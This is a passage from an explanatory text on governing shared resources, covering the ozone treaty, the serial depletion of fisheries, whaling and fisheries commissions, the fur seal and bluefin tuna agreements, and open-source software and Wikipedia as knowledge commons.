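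Poorer countries had done little to cause the damage and did not want to pay to repair it. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover these countries' additional costs, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty. Both joined within two years. This was a form of proportionality (principle 2B), since the countries that had caused most of the damage paid most of the cost.

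Members report their production and consumption to the treaty's secretariat, and scientists independently measure the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. This was the problem Young had described, because China had joined the treaty but some factories there were ignoring it. Only the Chinese government could close the factories, and emissions fell after it stepped up enforcement.

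### How much was luck

Conditions for the treaty were also unusually favourable. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986 and played an important part in the negotiations. It could expect to sell the substitutes, and a treaty would bind its competitors too.

The United States, the largest economy, had reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did. In the late 1980s, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the controls would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefits at more than $1.3 trillion even if no other country took part, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. The figures cover many decades and depend heavily on how the agency valued a life, but the gap is so wide that the estimate could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion.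 The United States fits Olson's case of a member with so much at stake that it gains even by paying alone.

DeSombre (2000) summed up how hard it is to generalise from the Montreal Protocol in the subtitle of *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, "Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular". Efforts to limit climate change lack most of the protocol's advantages, since greenhouse gases come from millions of sources in almost every part of the economy.

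The same treaty later had more trouble with methyl bromide, a gas farmers used to kill soil pests. Rich countries were due to stop using it by 2005, except for a few exempted uses. But good substitutes were harder to find, and *Dangerous Holes in Global Environmental Governance* (2008) records that a representative of California's strawberry growers warned a 2004 treaty meeting of "serious consequences to an industry with 600 growers". American strawberry growers went on using it under exemptions for more than a decade. The treaty's fund, trade measures and regular meetings were already in place and helped bring in reluctant countries, but they couldn't by themselves make up for the lack of a good substitute.

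## Mobile fleets that strip one ground after another

Fishing boats can leave a ground once they have emptied it, and so can the merchants who buy the catch. Governments in the ozone treaty don't have that option because they all depend on the same atmosphere.

### The bandit who stays

Warlords ruled much of China in the 1920s, taxing people heavily and keeping much of the money. Yet most people under one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to White Wolf, a roving bandit whose army he defeated. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explained why. A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next one, and people who expect this produce little. A stationary bandit, who settles in a place and keeps other thieves out, takes only a part, so that people have a reason to keep producing and he can tax them again next year.

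The difference between roving and stationary bandits depends on how far ahead they look. Olson added that a ruler with no reason to care about his country's future output has the incentives of a roving bandit, and becomes one. Tyler Cowen objected in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) that real stationary bandits, such as Stalin and Mao, did not behave like businessmen maximising profit. This objection is weaker when the theory is applied to fishing companies.

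Berkes, Hughes and colleagues (2006), in *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources*, applied Olson's term "roving bandits" to fishing. They argued that fishing can deplete stocks faster than regulators can respond. They counted distant markets as bandits, as well as boats from elsewhere, because a buyer who can switch suppliers has no more stake in a particular bay than a visiting crew.

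### What a fishing ground is worth

Take an invented fishing ground that holds 100 tonnes of shellfish and regrows 5 tonnes a year. Its owner can sell all 100 tonnes now or take 5 tonnes every year for ever. If he discounts the future at 4 per cent a year, the lasting harvest is worth

5 / 0.04 = 125 tonnes

to him today, so he conserves the ground. A fleet with no assured return values the future catch at nothing and takes the 100 tonnes.

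The owner's restraint also depends on his keeping others out. Suppose that each year there is a probability *q* that outsiders strip the ground before he takes his 5 tonnes. The lasting harvest is then worth

5(1 − *q*) / (0.04 + *q*).

If the risk is 1 per cent a year, his future catches are worth 99 tonnes, and he does slightly better by emptying the ground himself. If it is 20 per cent, they are worth about 17 tonnes. An owner who cannot defend his boundary therefore soon has the same incentive as the fleet to strip the ground.

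Even a secure owner may not conserve a stock that grows slowly. If the stock regrew by only 3 tonnes a year, the lasting harvest would be worth 75 tonnes, and he would take the 100 tonnes instead. This could apply to sea cucumbers, soft-bodied animals that live on the seabed. Anderson, Flemming and colleagues (2011), in *Serial exploitation of global sea cucumber fisheries*, cited an estimate that tropical fishers may have to take less than 5 per cent of the original stock each year to avoid depleting it.

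Rising prices could change the owner's decision. The price of one prized Asian species rose 170-fold between 1960 and 2004, or about 12 per cent a year. An owner who had foreseen this would have gained by leaving the animals in the sea, but the rise gave fishers who didn't own the stock a reason to catch the animals that remained.

### Urchins for Japan

Maine's sea urchin fishery boomed and went into decline in less time than the fishers of Alanya took to work out their rota.

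Japanese diners prize urchin roe, and as Japan's stocks declined, its buyers looked abroad. Californian divers began collecting urchins for them in the early 1970s. In Maine, urchins multiplied in the mid-1980s after the fish that ate them disappeared. According to passages from Berkes and colleagues reprinted in *Marine resources and property rights* (2006), an unregulated harvest began there in 1987 and grew faster than the state was prepared for. Eilperin reported in *Fisheries being plundered, researchers say* (2006) that catches peaked in 1993 and then fell steeply. The marine scientist Bob Steneck said in the University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries* that almost all of Maine's 1,500 urchin harvesters were out of business by 2006.

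Those harvesters were from Maine, but living near the urchins did not make them protect the stock. A diver who left an urchin to grow would probably have lost it to another diver. Steneck contrasted the urchin harvesters with the state's lobster fishers, who had learned to conserve their stock. Harbour gangs defended the lobster grounds, but nobody had an established claim to the urchins. Maine later began managing the urchins jointly with the harvesters, but this failed to save the fishery.

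### Sea cucumbers for Hong Kong

Sea cucumbers are easy to overfish. People can gather them by hand in shallow water and dry them, so even a remote village can supply the Chinese market. The world's recorded catch grew from about 2,300 tonnes in 1950 to 30,500 in 2006. Anderson and colleagues found that the catch in a typical country rose quickly, peaked briefly and then fell almost as fast.

New fisheries also opened farther and farther from Hong Kong, the main market. The typical distance doubled about every 19 years, according to the published estimate. Newer fisheries also seemed to peak and decline sooner. In the team's model, a fishery that started in 1960 took 34 years to reach its peak catch, while one that started in 1990 took 6. Egypt's took even less time. It began in 1998 and grew so much that the Red Sea authorities banned it in 2000. Illegal fishing continued, the government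 briefly reopened the fishery, and the stocks had collapsed by 2003.

Eriksson, Osterblom and colleagues (2015), in *Contagious exploitation of marine resources*, used Hong Kong's import records to follow the later spread.

| | 1996 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries supplying Hong Kong | 35 | 83 |
| Exports from the ten largest suppliers of 1996 | 4,481 tonnes | 2,445 tonnes |
| Those ten countries' share of the trade | 92% | 43% |

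The total trade stayed fairly steady because new suppliers made up for the decline of the old ones, so a shopper in Hong Kong would have seen little sign of the decline. By 2011, countries with a sea cucumber fishery had more than 90 per cent of the world's tropical coastline, although people were not necessarily fishing all of it.

Among the 48 countries that joined the trade after 1996, those farther from Hong Kong no longer started later, and the quality of a country's government did not predict when it joined. Eriksson and colleagues compared the pattern to an epidemic, which jumps long distances by air and then spreads to neighbouring places. The two studies are compatible, since cheaper transport and better communications could have removed an obstacle that slowed the earlier expansion. Catches have kept rising since, and Conand (2017), in *Expansion of global sea cucumber fisheries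 buoys exports*, judged that the fisheries were growing faster than countries' ability to manage them.

### What catch records can prove

A catch record shows what people reported landing, not how many animals were left. Catches can fall because a stock collapses or because a government limits fishing, as Japan's did between the 1970s and 1990s. Anderson and colleagues therefore also checked local reports, which described populations declining from overfishing in 30 of 37 fisheries, so depletion probably explains most of the falls.

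The order in which fisheries open doesn't show that the collapse of one caused the next to open. Growing demand and cheaper freight could have opened new grounds even if the old ones had stayed healthy. Anderson and colleagues said they had tested for serial exploitation, not serial depletion. The records also list countries rather than boats or buyers, so they can't show whether the same people moved from place to place.

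The apparent increase in speed comes partly from the method. The catch data ended in 2006, and the analysis left out fisheries whose catches were still growing. A fishery that started in 1990 could therefore be included only if it peaked within 16 years, while one that started in 1960 had 46 years to peak. Slow recent fisheries were more likely to be excluded, which makes recent fisheries look faster as a group.

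The catch and trade figures are also poor. In 2006, reported imports of sea cucumbers were 2.3 times reported exports. One estimate put Indonesia's reported catch at a quarter of its actual catch. Dates and broad trends are therefore more reliable than tonnages.

### Puerto Peñasco

Puerto Peñasco is a fishing and tourist town at the northern end of the Gulf of California, in Mexico. Its commercial divers collect rock scallops and black murex snails. In 2002 a cooperative of 22 divers closed about 30 per cent of their grounds to fishing without waiting for official permission, creating two reserves along the coast and a third around San Jorge Island, farther out. *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* (Cudney-Bueno and Basurto, 2009) describes what happened next. Cudney-Bueno had helped to run the divers' meetings and led the monitoring.

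The coastal reserves were easy to watch from the shore or from other boats. Anyone who took a scallop left half its shell on the rock, where the white inside stood out against the reef. Divers surveyed the reserves with the researchers, and their reports to the cooperative often ended false rumours of poaching.

Penalties began with a warning or a confrontation on the spot, and could in principle end with expulsion. Shame was the main deterrent. Divers thought it as bad to be known as an accuser as a cheat, so someone would usually raise a breach at a meeting without naming the culprit, who assumed that others knew. Only older, respected divers made direct accusations.

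The researchers confirmed 13 cases of poaching in at least 2,000 fishing trips over about two years. Young rock scallops became up to 41 per cent denser in the coastal reserves and 21 per cent denser in areas still open to fishing. Two good breeding years might explain part of the increase, but the divers credited the reserves and wanted to keep them.

News of the recovery spread along the coast. In 2004 divers arrived from more than 300 kilometres away, eight hours by boat, and began fishing around the island. The navy and the local fisheries office had helped with patrols before, but only because officials there were on good terms with the cooperative's divers. The head of the fisheries office had since been replaced, and the help stopped. The reserves had no legal standing, so the cooperative had no right to make anyone leave. Its members confronted the newcomers at least three times and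 seriously considered using force, but decided against it because of the legal consequences.

The local divers who had once fished the island most then decided to take what they could before the outsiders got it all. Shellfish numbers there halved in a month. Other members started fishing in the coastal reserves, which no outsider had touched, because they saw no point in holding back while their colleagues brought in large catches and threatened to push prices down. In less than two months every member had fished in a reserve.

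The friendships that had supported the rules now made them harder to restore. Nobody wanted to accuse a relative of something he had done himself, and some members stayed away from meetings to avoid one another. Of six meetings held between June 2004 and December 2005, only one had enough people to make a binding decision.

In 2006 the Mexican government gave the cooperative the exclusive right to collect rock scallops on its grounds, provided it followed an approved plan with catch limits and closures. The divers resumed their surveys and started coming to meetings again. Cudney-Bueno and Basurto relied on a local conservation group for this account and gave no figures for the shellfish, so the account is evidence that cooperation recovered, but not that the scallop stock recovered.

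The cooperative had met most of Ostrom's principles, but it lacked government recognition (principle 7). Recognition was only weakly associated with success in the coded village cases. Puerto Peñasco suggests this may be because a group hardly needs recognition until outsiders arrive. It is unclear from this case how much recognition alone would have helped, because the cooperative lost its friendly officials at nearly the same time as the boats arrived.

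### Ways of keeping the boats out

Berkes and colleagues recommended giving people rights to a resource so that they gain by looking after it, and putting the rules in place before buyers arrive. Such rights suit scallops and sea cucumbers, which move little. They are harder to apply to fish that swim out of the area, and they are worth little unless somebody defends them. Making the rules early enough is also difficult, because officials seldom know which animal will become valuable next.

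Many governments have acted only after the damage. Dialogue Earth counted 24 countries that had closed their sea cucumber fisheries or tried to. British Columbia cut quotas and restricted licences after an early boom, and its catches recovered. But it had a capable government and a fishery small enough to control.

Stricter enforcement in one place can also send boats to another, as monitoring in Uganda seems to have sent woodcutters into the neighbouring forest. Eriksson and colleagues described how British patrols in the south-west Atlantic helped push boats fishing for Patagonian toothfish, a valuable deep-water fish, eastward to South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. The stock there collapsed within a few years. The boats went on to French and then Australian islands, and when those governments tightened their controls, illegal fishing moved closer to the Antarctic ice.

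Trade rules can cover a product wherever people catch it. Under CITES, the international convention on trade in endangered species, a country that exports a species on its second list must certify that the trade does not threaten the species' survival. Ecuador had put one sea cucumber species on a weaker list by 2011, and member countries have since added several others to the second list. Smuggling limits the effect of these listings, and the gap between reported imports and exports suggests that much of the trade already goes unrecorded.

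Countries can also control fleets at port, because even a boat that never visits its home country has to land its catch somewhere. A treaty in force since 2016 requires members to refuse port services to foreign boats that they have good reason to think fished illegally. China, which has the largest distant-water fleet, joined in 2025. But inspectors can catch only boats that broke a rule, and 38 per cent of the sea cucumber fisheries that Anderson and colleagues reviewed had no real regulations.

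Satellites have made it much cheaper to watch the open sea. Many ships broadcast their position by radio to avoid collisions, and radar can detect a vessel whose crew has switched the signal off. In July 2025, Jennifer Raynor and colleagues reported in *Science* that marine reserves that ban industrial fishing had about one fishing vessel for every 20,000 square kilometres, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters. The bans may be working, but governments may also have put strict reserves where few companies wanted to fish. In the same issue, Raphaël Seguin and colleagues reported industrial fishing boats in about half of the coastal protected areas they studied, many of which allow some fishing. About two-thirds of the boats did not appear in public tracking data.

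Tracking helps most where somebody has the authority to act on it. Every year hundreds of squid boats, many of them Chinese, gather just outside Argentina's 200-mile limit, with lamps so bright that satellites can photograph them at night. Argentina can arrest a crew that crosses the line, but no international body limits the squid catch beyond it.

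## Fisheries and whaling commissions: states as the users of a commons

Governments have set up regional fisheries management organisations for most valuable fish on the high seas, though not for the squid off Argentina. *Follow the Leader* traces this kind of cooperation back to at least the 1920s and counts 16 organisations that can adopt binding rules. No court or police force has authority over their members.

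### How a fisheries commission works

Each organisation covers an area of sea, a group of species or both. The states that fish there join by accepting its convention. As Oceanographic Magazine's *Global fisheries bodies 'falling short' ahead of High Seas Treaty* explains, a scientific committee usually advises on how much fish the members can safely catch. Delegates then meet, typically once a year, to set a total catch, which they often divide into national quotas. Each government enforces the rules on its own boats. Some organisations also let members inspect one another's boats at sea, but the boat's home country normally decides on any penalty.

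Under a 1995 United Nations agreement, states that want to fish a stock regulated by a fisheries organisation must join the organisation or follow its rules. A boat's owner can avoid this requirement by registering the boat in a country that has not accepted the agreement.

Some organisations decide by consensus, so one member can block a rule for everyone. If each of 27 members has an independent 5 per cent chance of blocking a proposal, it passes 25 per cent of the time (0.95²⁷). With four members, it would pass 81 per cent of the time. The commission for Antarctic marine life has 27 members. In 2026 they failed for the tenth year running to agree on protecting the waters off the western Antarctic Peninsula, according to The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas*.

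Other organisations decide by vote, which prevents one state from blocking the rest. But a government that objects in time is not bound by the result, so the states with the most to lose from a limit can exempt themselves.

### Whaling by the unit

Fifteen governments signed the whaling convention in Washington in December 1946. They wanted to conserve whales so that the industry could develop in an orderly way, and they created the International Whaling Commission to set the rules. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, describe how the commission's members undermined that aim.

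The commission limited the Antarctic catch in blue whale units, which earlier agreements had used to control the supply of whale oil. One unit was a blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. A limit of 15,000 units allowed 15,000 blue whales, 90,000 sei whales or any equivalent mixture. When blue whales became scarce, crews could fill the limit with fin whales and still kill every blue whale they met, since each blue whale saved them the work of catching two fin whales.

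The convention also prohibited the commission from dividing the total catch limit among countries. Fleets raced to catch as much as they could before the limit was reached, a contest members called the "Whaling Olympics".

In 1954 the commission's scientists recommended a limit of 14,500 units, but the commission kept the limit at 15,500. It agreed to 15,000 the next year, and seven governments objected to a further cut to 14,500. Dutch scientists disputed every estimate that showed a decline.

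In 1958 the five main whaling countries began negotiating national quotas outside the commission. During the talks, Norway and the Netherlands left the convention for a time. The 1962 agreement gave Japan 33 per cent of the catch, Norway 32, the Soviet Union 20, Britain 9 and the Netherlands 6. Meanwhile, three outside experts had begun the commission's first formal assessment of whale stocks. The catch limit fell to 9,000 units for the 1963–64 season and 4,500 two years later, but by then far fewer whales remained.

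### The Soviet catch

The Soviet Union had been cheating since 1948. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that its fleets killed 534,119 whales and failed to report 178,726 of them, or one in three. In the Antarctic, the fleets killed 48,721 humpbacks but reported only 2,710. They killed about 25,000 of these humpbacks in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961, and whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close for lack of whales.

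Soviet planners set production targets without regard to how many whales were left. Crews that met their target earned a bonus of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary, and the next year's target was often whatever they had just achieved. Government inspectors sailed with the fleets and fined crews for breaking the rules, but Moscow told the inspectors to help meet the targets. In 1966 one fleet's inspectors recorded that 73 per cent of its catch was illegal.

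The Soviet fleets were following their government's orders, unlike the Chinese factories that broke the ozone treaty. In the 1950s, Soviet delegates publicly supported lower limits and criticised the countries that objected.

False reports also led the commission to adopt a harmful rule. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of small female sperm whales but reported many of them as males. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to take females, which were already severely depleted.

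Other members suspected cheating, though probably not on this scale. The Soviet Union had agreed to take only 20 per cent of the Antarctic catch while it increased its fleets there from two to four. When Soviet scientists or whalers asked about the illegal catches, officials sometimes told them that every other country was cheating too, and that any whale they spared would go to a capitalist fleet. Conditional cooperators who believe this have no reason to limit their catch, and without independent inspection nobody could show them it was false.

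### Observers arrive after eighteen years

Norway proposed international observers in 1954. The Soviet delegation first refused to discuss the proposal until all the Antarctic whaling countries had returned to the convention, then until governments had ratified the quotas, and then until they had renegotiated the quotas. It also insisted that observers on Soviet ships come from communist countries. Japan often helped delay the scheme, which did not start until 1972.

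Japan had its own reason to avoid inspection. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compared the lengths that Japanese fleets reported for female sperm whales in the Southern Hemisphere with the true lengths in one Soviet fleet's secret records.

| Females at least 11.6 metres long | 1960–1971 | After observers arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, as reported | 98.1% | 9.1% |
| Soviet fleet, true figures | 2.8% | 4.1% |

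The two countries hunted in similar waters, so Japan's early figures are almost certainly false. But the drop after 1971 can't be attributed to observers alone, because the lower minimum length also came into force in 1972, and crews no longer had to add as much to a small whale's length to make it legal.

Observers did not end the cheating. *Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) found that illegal Soviet catches continued after 1972. *What's the catch?* gives distraction and collusion as reasons observers missed offences, and notes that a single inspector could not stay on deck 24 hours a day.

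### The moratorium and its exemptions

The commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, and it took effect in 1986. Whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, according to IISD's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). The moratorium could get the three-quarters majority it needed because any state could join the commission, and many members had stopped hunting whales or had never hunted them.

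Norway objected to the moratorium and is not bound by it. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that lets it hunt. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It then issued permits to kill whales for research, which the convention allows, and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research. Indigenous communities may hunt for subsistence under separate limits. NOAA's *U.S. sees progress at International Whaling Commission meeting* says members have extended these limits for six years from 2026.

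In 2010 members considered letting Japan, Norway and Iceland hunt under agreed quotas for ten years. *Genetic evidence of illegal trade in protected whales*, published that year, argued that the history of commercial whaling gave little reason to trust such a deal without independent monitoring. The talks collapsed (Taipei Times, 2010), and the ban stayed in place. In 2018 members rejected another Japanese proposal to resume commercial whaling. Japan left in 2019 and began hunting commercially in its own waters, but stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

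The commission now has 89 members. At its meeting in Hobart in 2026, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that could have led to a return to commercial whaling. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that the resolution was withdrawn on the last day. A proposed sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of the three-quarters majority it needed. taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* adds that Norway, Iceland and Japan still hunt whales commercially, although Iceland's government plans a bill next spring that could end whaling there permanently.

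Many humpback populations have grown strongly since the whaling stopped, but only partly because of the moratorium. Depletion and ageing ships had closed most of the Soviet fleets by 1980, and cheaper oils had replaced whale oil. Most countries had lost interest in whaling before the ban, and it has not bound the countries that still wanted to hunt whales.

### Paying states to stop hunting seals

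Northern fur seals spend much of the year at sea but breed on a few islands in the North Pacific, most of which belonged to the United States and Russia. In the late nineteenth century, Canadian and Japanese crews began shooting them in the open sea. Many of the dead seals sank before the crews could reach them. Many others were nursing mothers, whose pups then starved on land. The United States tried to seize Canadian boats, but an international tribunal ruled in 1893 that it had no right to protect the seals beyond its own waters.

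In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, agreed to ban sealing at sea except for traditional Indigenous hunting. The United States and Russia would each give 15 per cent of the skins from their islands to Japan and another 15 per cent to Canada. Japan, which controlled one small breeding island, would share 30 per cent of its skins among the other three.

Suppose one country owns the islands and could earn 100 a year there if nobody hunted at sea. Two other countries earn 10 each from hunting at sea, which reduces the owner's earnings to 40. If they stop and each receives 15 per cent of the full harvest, they get 15 each and the owner keeps 70, so all three gain. The payments they receive also grow with the herd, which gives them a reason to protect it.

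A country could still cheat by taking its 15 and sending boats out for another 10. The treaty therefore provided for patrols and let navies seize offending ships. Members also had to refuse imports of sealskins without official marks, which mattered because London was the centre of the trade.

The American herd had fallen to a few hundred thousand seals by 1911 and grew to well over a million by the 1940s. Japan withdrew in 1941, claiming that the seals were eating too many fish, but the four countries made a similar agreement in 1957 that lasted until 1984. The seals were easier to govern than most shared resources because only four states had to agree, and all the seals came ashore each year where someone could count them.

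### How bluefin tuna recovered

Atlantic bluefin tuna cross the open ocean, and far more than four states catch them. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) has managed them since 1969, and for decades it managed them badly. In 2006 its scientists advised cutting the catch from the larger, eastern stock to about 15,000 tonnes a year. Members set a quota of 29,500 tonnes for 2007, and fleets caught an estimated 61,000. Reviewers appointed by ICCAT called its management of the fishery an international disgrace.

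In 2010 Monaco proposed banning international trade in the fish under CITES. Governments rejected the ban, but the threat gave ICCAT's members, especially Japan, the main buyer, a reason to show they could manage the fishery themselves. They had already begun to tighten the rules, and they cut the quota to 13,500 tonnes for 2010 and 12,900 for 2011.

Enforcement also improved. Since 2008 each catch has needed an official document that stays with it from the boat to the final importer, and members must refuse fish without one. Observers sail on all the large net boats, which take most of the catch. The season for these boats shrank to about a month, and a country that exceeds its quota has the excess deducted from its later quotas.

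The eastern stock recovered faster than many scientists had expected. Several good breeding years helped, so the new rules were not the only cause. In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the species from "endangered" to "least concern", and by 2023 the eastern quota was 40,570 tonnes. The smaller western stock is still well below its level in the 1970s. Smuggling continued, and in 2018 police in Europe arrested 79 people over a trade they estimated at 2,500 tonnes a year.

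In 2022 ICCAT adopted a formula that sets bluefin quotas from measurements of the stock. Pew Charitable Trusts (2025) credits such rules, called harvest strategies, with starting to shift fisheries organisations away from short-term profit. Members agree on the formula before they know next year's quota, so they have less to fight over when the stock falls.

### Scoring the organisations

In *Failing the high seas*, Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly (2010) scored 18 regional fisheries management organisations on how well their written rules matched 26 good practices. The average score was 57 per cent. They also scored the condition of 48 stocks managed by 14 of these organisations. A stock received three points if it was neither depleted nor overfished, one if it was only depleted or only overfished, and none if it was both. The average score was 49 per cent, and 32 of the 48 stocks were depleted,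 overfished or both.

| | Score for written rules | Score for stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Western and Central Pacific tuna | 74% | 67% |
| Whaling commission | 63% | 33% |
| ICCAT | 57% | 38% |
| Southern bluefin tuna | 44% | 0% (one stock) |
| Antarctic marine life | 58% | 100% (one stock) |

They concluded that the two scores were unconnected, but the correlation was 0.45, and 14 organisations are too few to rule out a moderate link. Old damage also lowers an organisation's stock score. The whaling commission scored badly in 2010 largely because of whales that fleets had killed before 1982.

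Gabrielle Carmine and colleagues published a larger evaluation in 2025, which Mongabay's *Study finds more laggards than leaders among high seas fisheries managers* (2025) describes. They scored 16 organisations on 100 questions about their policies as of the end of 2021. The average score was 45.5 out of 100, and the best was 61.5. But on 94 of the questions, at least one organisation earned at least partial credit. On average, 56 per cent of an organisation's target stocks were overexploited or collapsed in 2018.

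Total scores again did not predict the condition of the stocks. Carmine suggested that good rules are often adopted too late. Five individual practices were associated with healthier stocks, including cutting the catch after overfishing and banning boats from transferring fish to other ships at sea. But with 100 questions to test, a few practices would probably look helpful by chance.

ISSF's *Recognizing Progress in Fisheries Management* (2025), from a foundation that works with the tuna industry, is more positive. It reports that a growing share of the world's tuna catch comes from stocks that are not subject to overfishing. This can be true even if many stocks are in poor condition, because depleted stocks contribute little to the catch. If five healthy stocks yield 18 tonnes each and five depleted ones yield 2 tonnes each, 90 per cent of the catch comes from healthy stocks.

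### Ostrom's principles among states

The three cases differ most on fit, monitoring and penalties.

| Principle | Whaling, 1949–1971 | Fur seals, 1911–1941 | Eastern bluefin since 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Weak: states could leave and return | Strong: four states, a few islands | Fair: national quotas, but wide-ranging fish |
| 2. Rules that fit | Poor: one limit for several species | Good: ended the most wasteful hunting | Good once quotas followed scientific advice |
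| 3. Collective choice | Yes, with a right to object | Yes | Yes, with a right to object |
| 4. Monitoring | Each country inspected its own fleet | Patrols and marked skins | Observers and catch documents |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | None against states | Seizure of ships and skins | Repayment of quota, possible trade bans |

In all three cases, governments could settle disputes (principle 6) only by negotiating, and the negotiations over whaling quotas show how long that can take. No higher authority could deny governments the right to organise (principle 7). They governed at several levels (principle 8), but in whaling, officials at the national level concealed the cheating.

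Both the failure and the successes met the collective-choice principle. Whaling states had a full say in the rules and used it to keep the limits too high. According to Mongabay, fishing companies' employees still attend meetings as part of national delegations, while conservation groups can usually only observe. Stern's version of the principle would give other affected people more of a say, as the whaling commission eventually did by admitting states that hunted no whales. The whaling states then used exemptions or left the commission.

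The case for monitoring is stronger. In 2014, Fleischman and colleagues counted Atlantic bluefin as a continuing failure with weak monitoring and penalties. Both have since improved and the eastern stock has recovered, though much lower quotas could account for most of the recovery. But those quotas would have had little effect if fleets had kept catching twice what they were allowed.

Commissions provide for graduated sanctions more often than they apply them. In the 1990s ICCAT told its members to stop importing bluefin from Belize, Honduras and Panama after warnings had failed, and in 2000 it did the same for Equatorial Guinea, which was a member. All four were minor fishing powers with little ability to retaliate. Trade bans also work only if the offender sells abroad. Mediterranean fleets depended on Japanese buyers, but Japan's whalers sell their catch at home, so closing foreign markets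 would cost them almost nothing.

### Two new agreements

A World Trade Organization agreement on fishing subsidies took effect in September 2025. It bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks without a plan to rebuild them, and for fishing on the high seas where no organisation is in charge. The last ban covers the squid grounds beyond Argentina's limit. The agreement does not cover the broader subsidies that keep oversized fleets at sea, and it will lapse in 2029 unless members agree on further rules or vote to keep it.

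The high seas treaty took effect in January 2026, but its members have yet to hold their first conference. If they cannot reach consensus, they will be able to create protected areas by a three-quarters vote. A government can object only on limited grounds and must then propose an alternative measure, so opting out will be harder than under the whaling convention. But the treaty must not undermine the existing fisheries organisations, so keeping fishing boats out of a protected area will usually still depend on those organisations.

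## Open-source projects and Wikipedia: what online records show

Millions of people can read the same encyclopedia article without using it up, whereas a whale that one fleet kills is gone for every other fleet. Wikipedia's volunteers have written over 7 million articles in English alone, according to Citizens and Technology Lab's *Discovering our Collective Potential with the Science of Wikipedia* (2026). Open-source developers likewise publish their code and let anyone use, change and share it. Both are public goods, so the usual danger is too few contributors rather than overuse.

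Open-source projects and Wikipedia have members in many countries, and some of these communities are far larger than any Ostrom studied in 1990. They also leave better records, because their websites keep most changes and discussions, for failed projects as well as successful ones. Researchers therefore depend less on which cases somebody chose to write up.

### What can run out

In *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), Charlotte Hess and Ostrom argued that even where copying is free, storing, checking and organising documents takes labour and equipment that can run short. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Garrido-Merchán uses the same distinction to propose commons for AI data, models and computing power.

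A thousand new users make almost no extra work for a program's author until some of them report faults. If the author gives up, the users still have their copies, but nobody repairs the program. Hess and Ostrom called this kind of failure "collective inaction". Yin, Chakraborti and colleagues apply the term to abandoned software in *Open Source Software Sustainability* (2022). Another danger is enclosure, when a company or government uses law or technology to shut people out of knowledge they used to share.

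Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg based their framework for comparing knowledge commons on Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework, which describes who may do what, with what information and payoffs, under which rules. Researchers using the newer framework also ask how the resource came to exist, because members of a knowledge commons often create what they share. *Governing the Digital Commons* (Sanfilippo, Frischmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such study, about the genetic data that customers gave the testing company 23andMe before it went bankrupt. Sharing that data can be harmful because each new holder is a further risk to the customers' privacy.

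### How many projects survive

*Preliminary steps toward a general theory of Internet-based collective-action* (Schweik and English, 2013) classified 174,333 projects by their status in 2009 on SourceForge, then a leading host for open-source software. Developers had abandoned 39 per cent before releasing anything and another 31 per cent after a first release. Only 14 per cent had succeeded, which meant producing three meaningful releases of a program that at least a few people found useful. The rest were still in progress.

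Many of the abandoned projects were no great loss, and some were probably students' homework. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) gives developers' reasons for the failure of 104 projects: a competitor had replaced 27 of them and 20 were obsolete, while the main contributor had lacked time in 18 cases and lost interest in another 18. Other people can also take over an abandoned project. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) found that developers had abandoned 315 of 1,932 popular projects on the hosting site GitHub, and that newcomers had revived 128 of these.

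Schweik and English also surveyed 1,403 developers. Before a first release, projects did better when their leaders worked hard and set clear goals. After the release, the number of downloads was the best predictor of success. They concluded that a large user community causes success. But their definition of success already required some users, and a program that lasts longer has more time to collect downloads.

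Most projects, whether successful or abandoned, had a "benevolent dictator", a leader who made the major decisions. This is only weak evidence against principle 3, because most teams had only one to three members. Larger successful projects tended to have somewhat more formal rules.

### Apache's apprentices

The Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit organisation, runs an incubator where new projects learn its methods. A project graduates when it has made at least two releases, complied with Apache's licence, and given people from at least three organisations the right to change its code. The last condition makes it harder for one company to take over a project or end it by leaving. Members discuss their work on public mailing lists, following the motto "If it didn't happen on the mailing list, it didn't happen", which is quoted in *Multi-Ecosystem Modeling of OSS Project Sustainability*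 (2026).

The incubator is a clear case of nesting (principle 8). In 2011, for example, contributors to the HCatalog project voted to approve their first release, then sent it to the incubator's leaders for a second approval.

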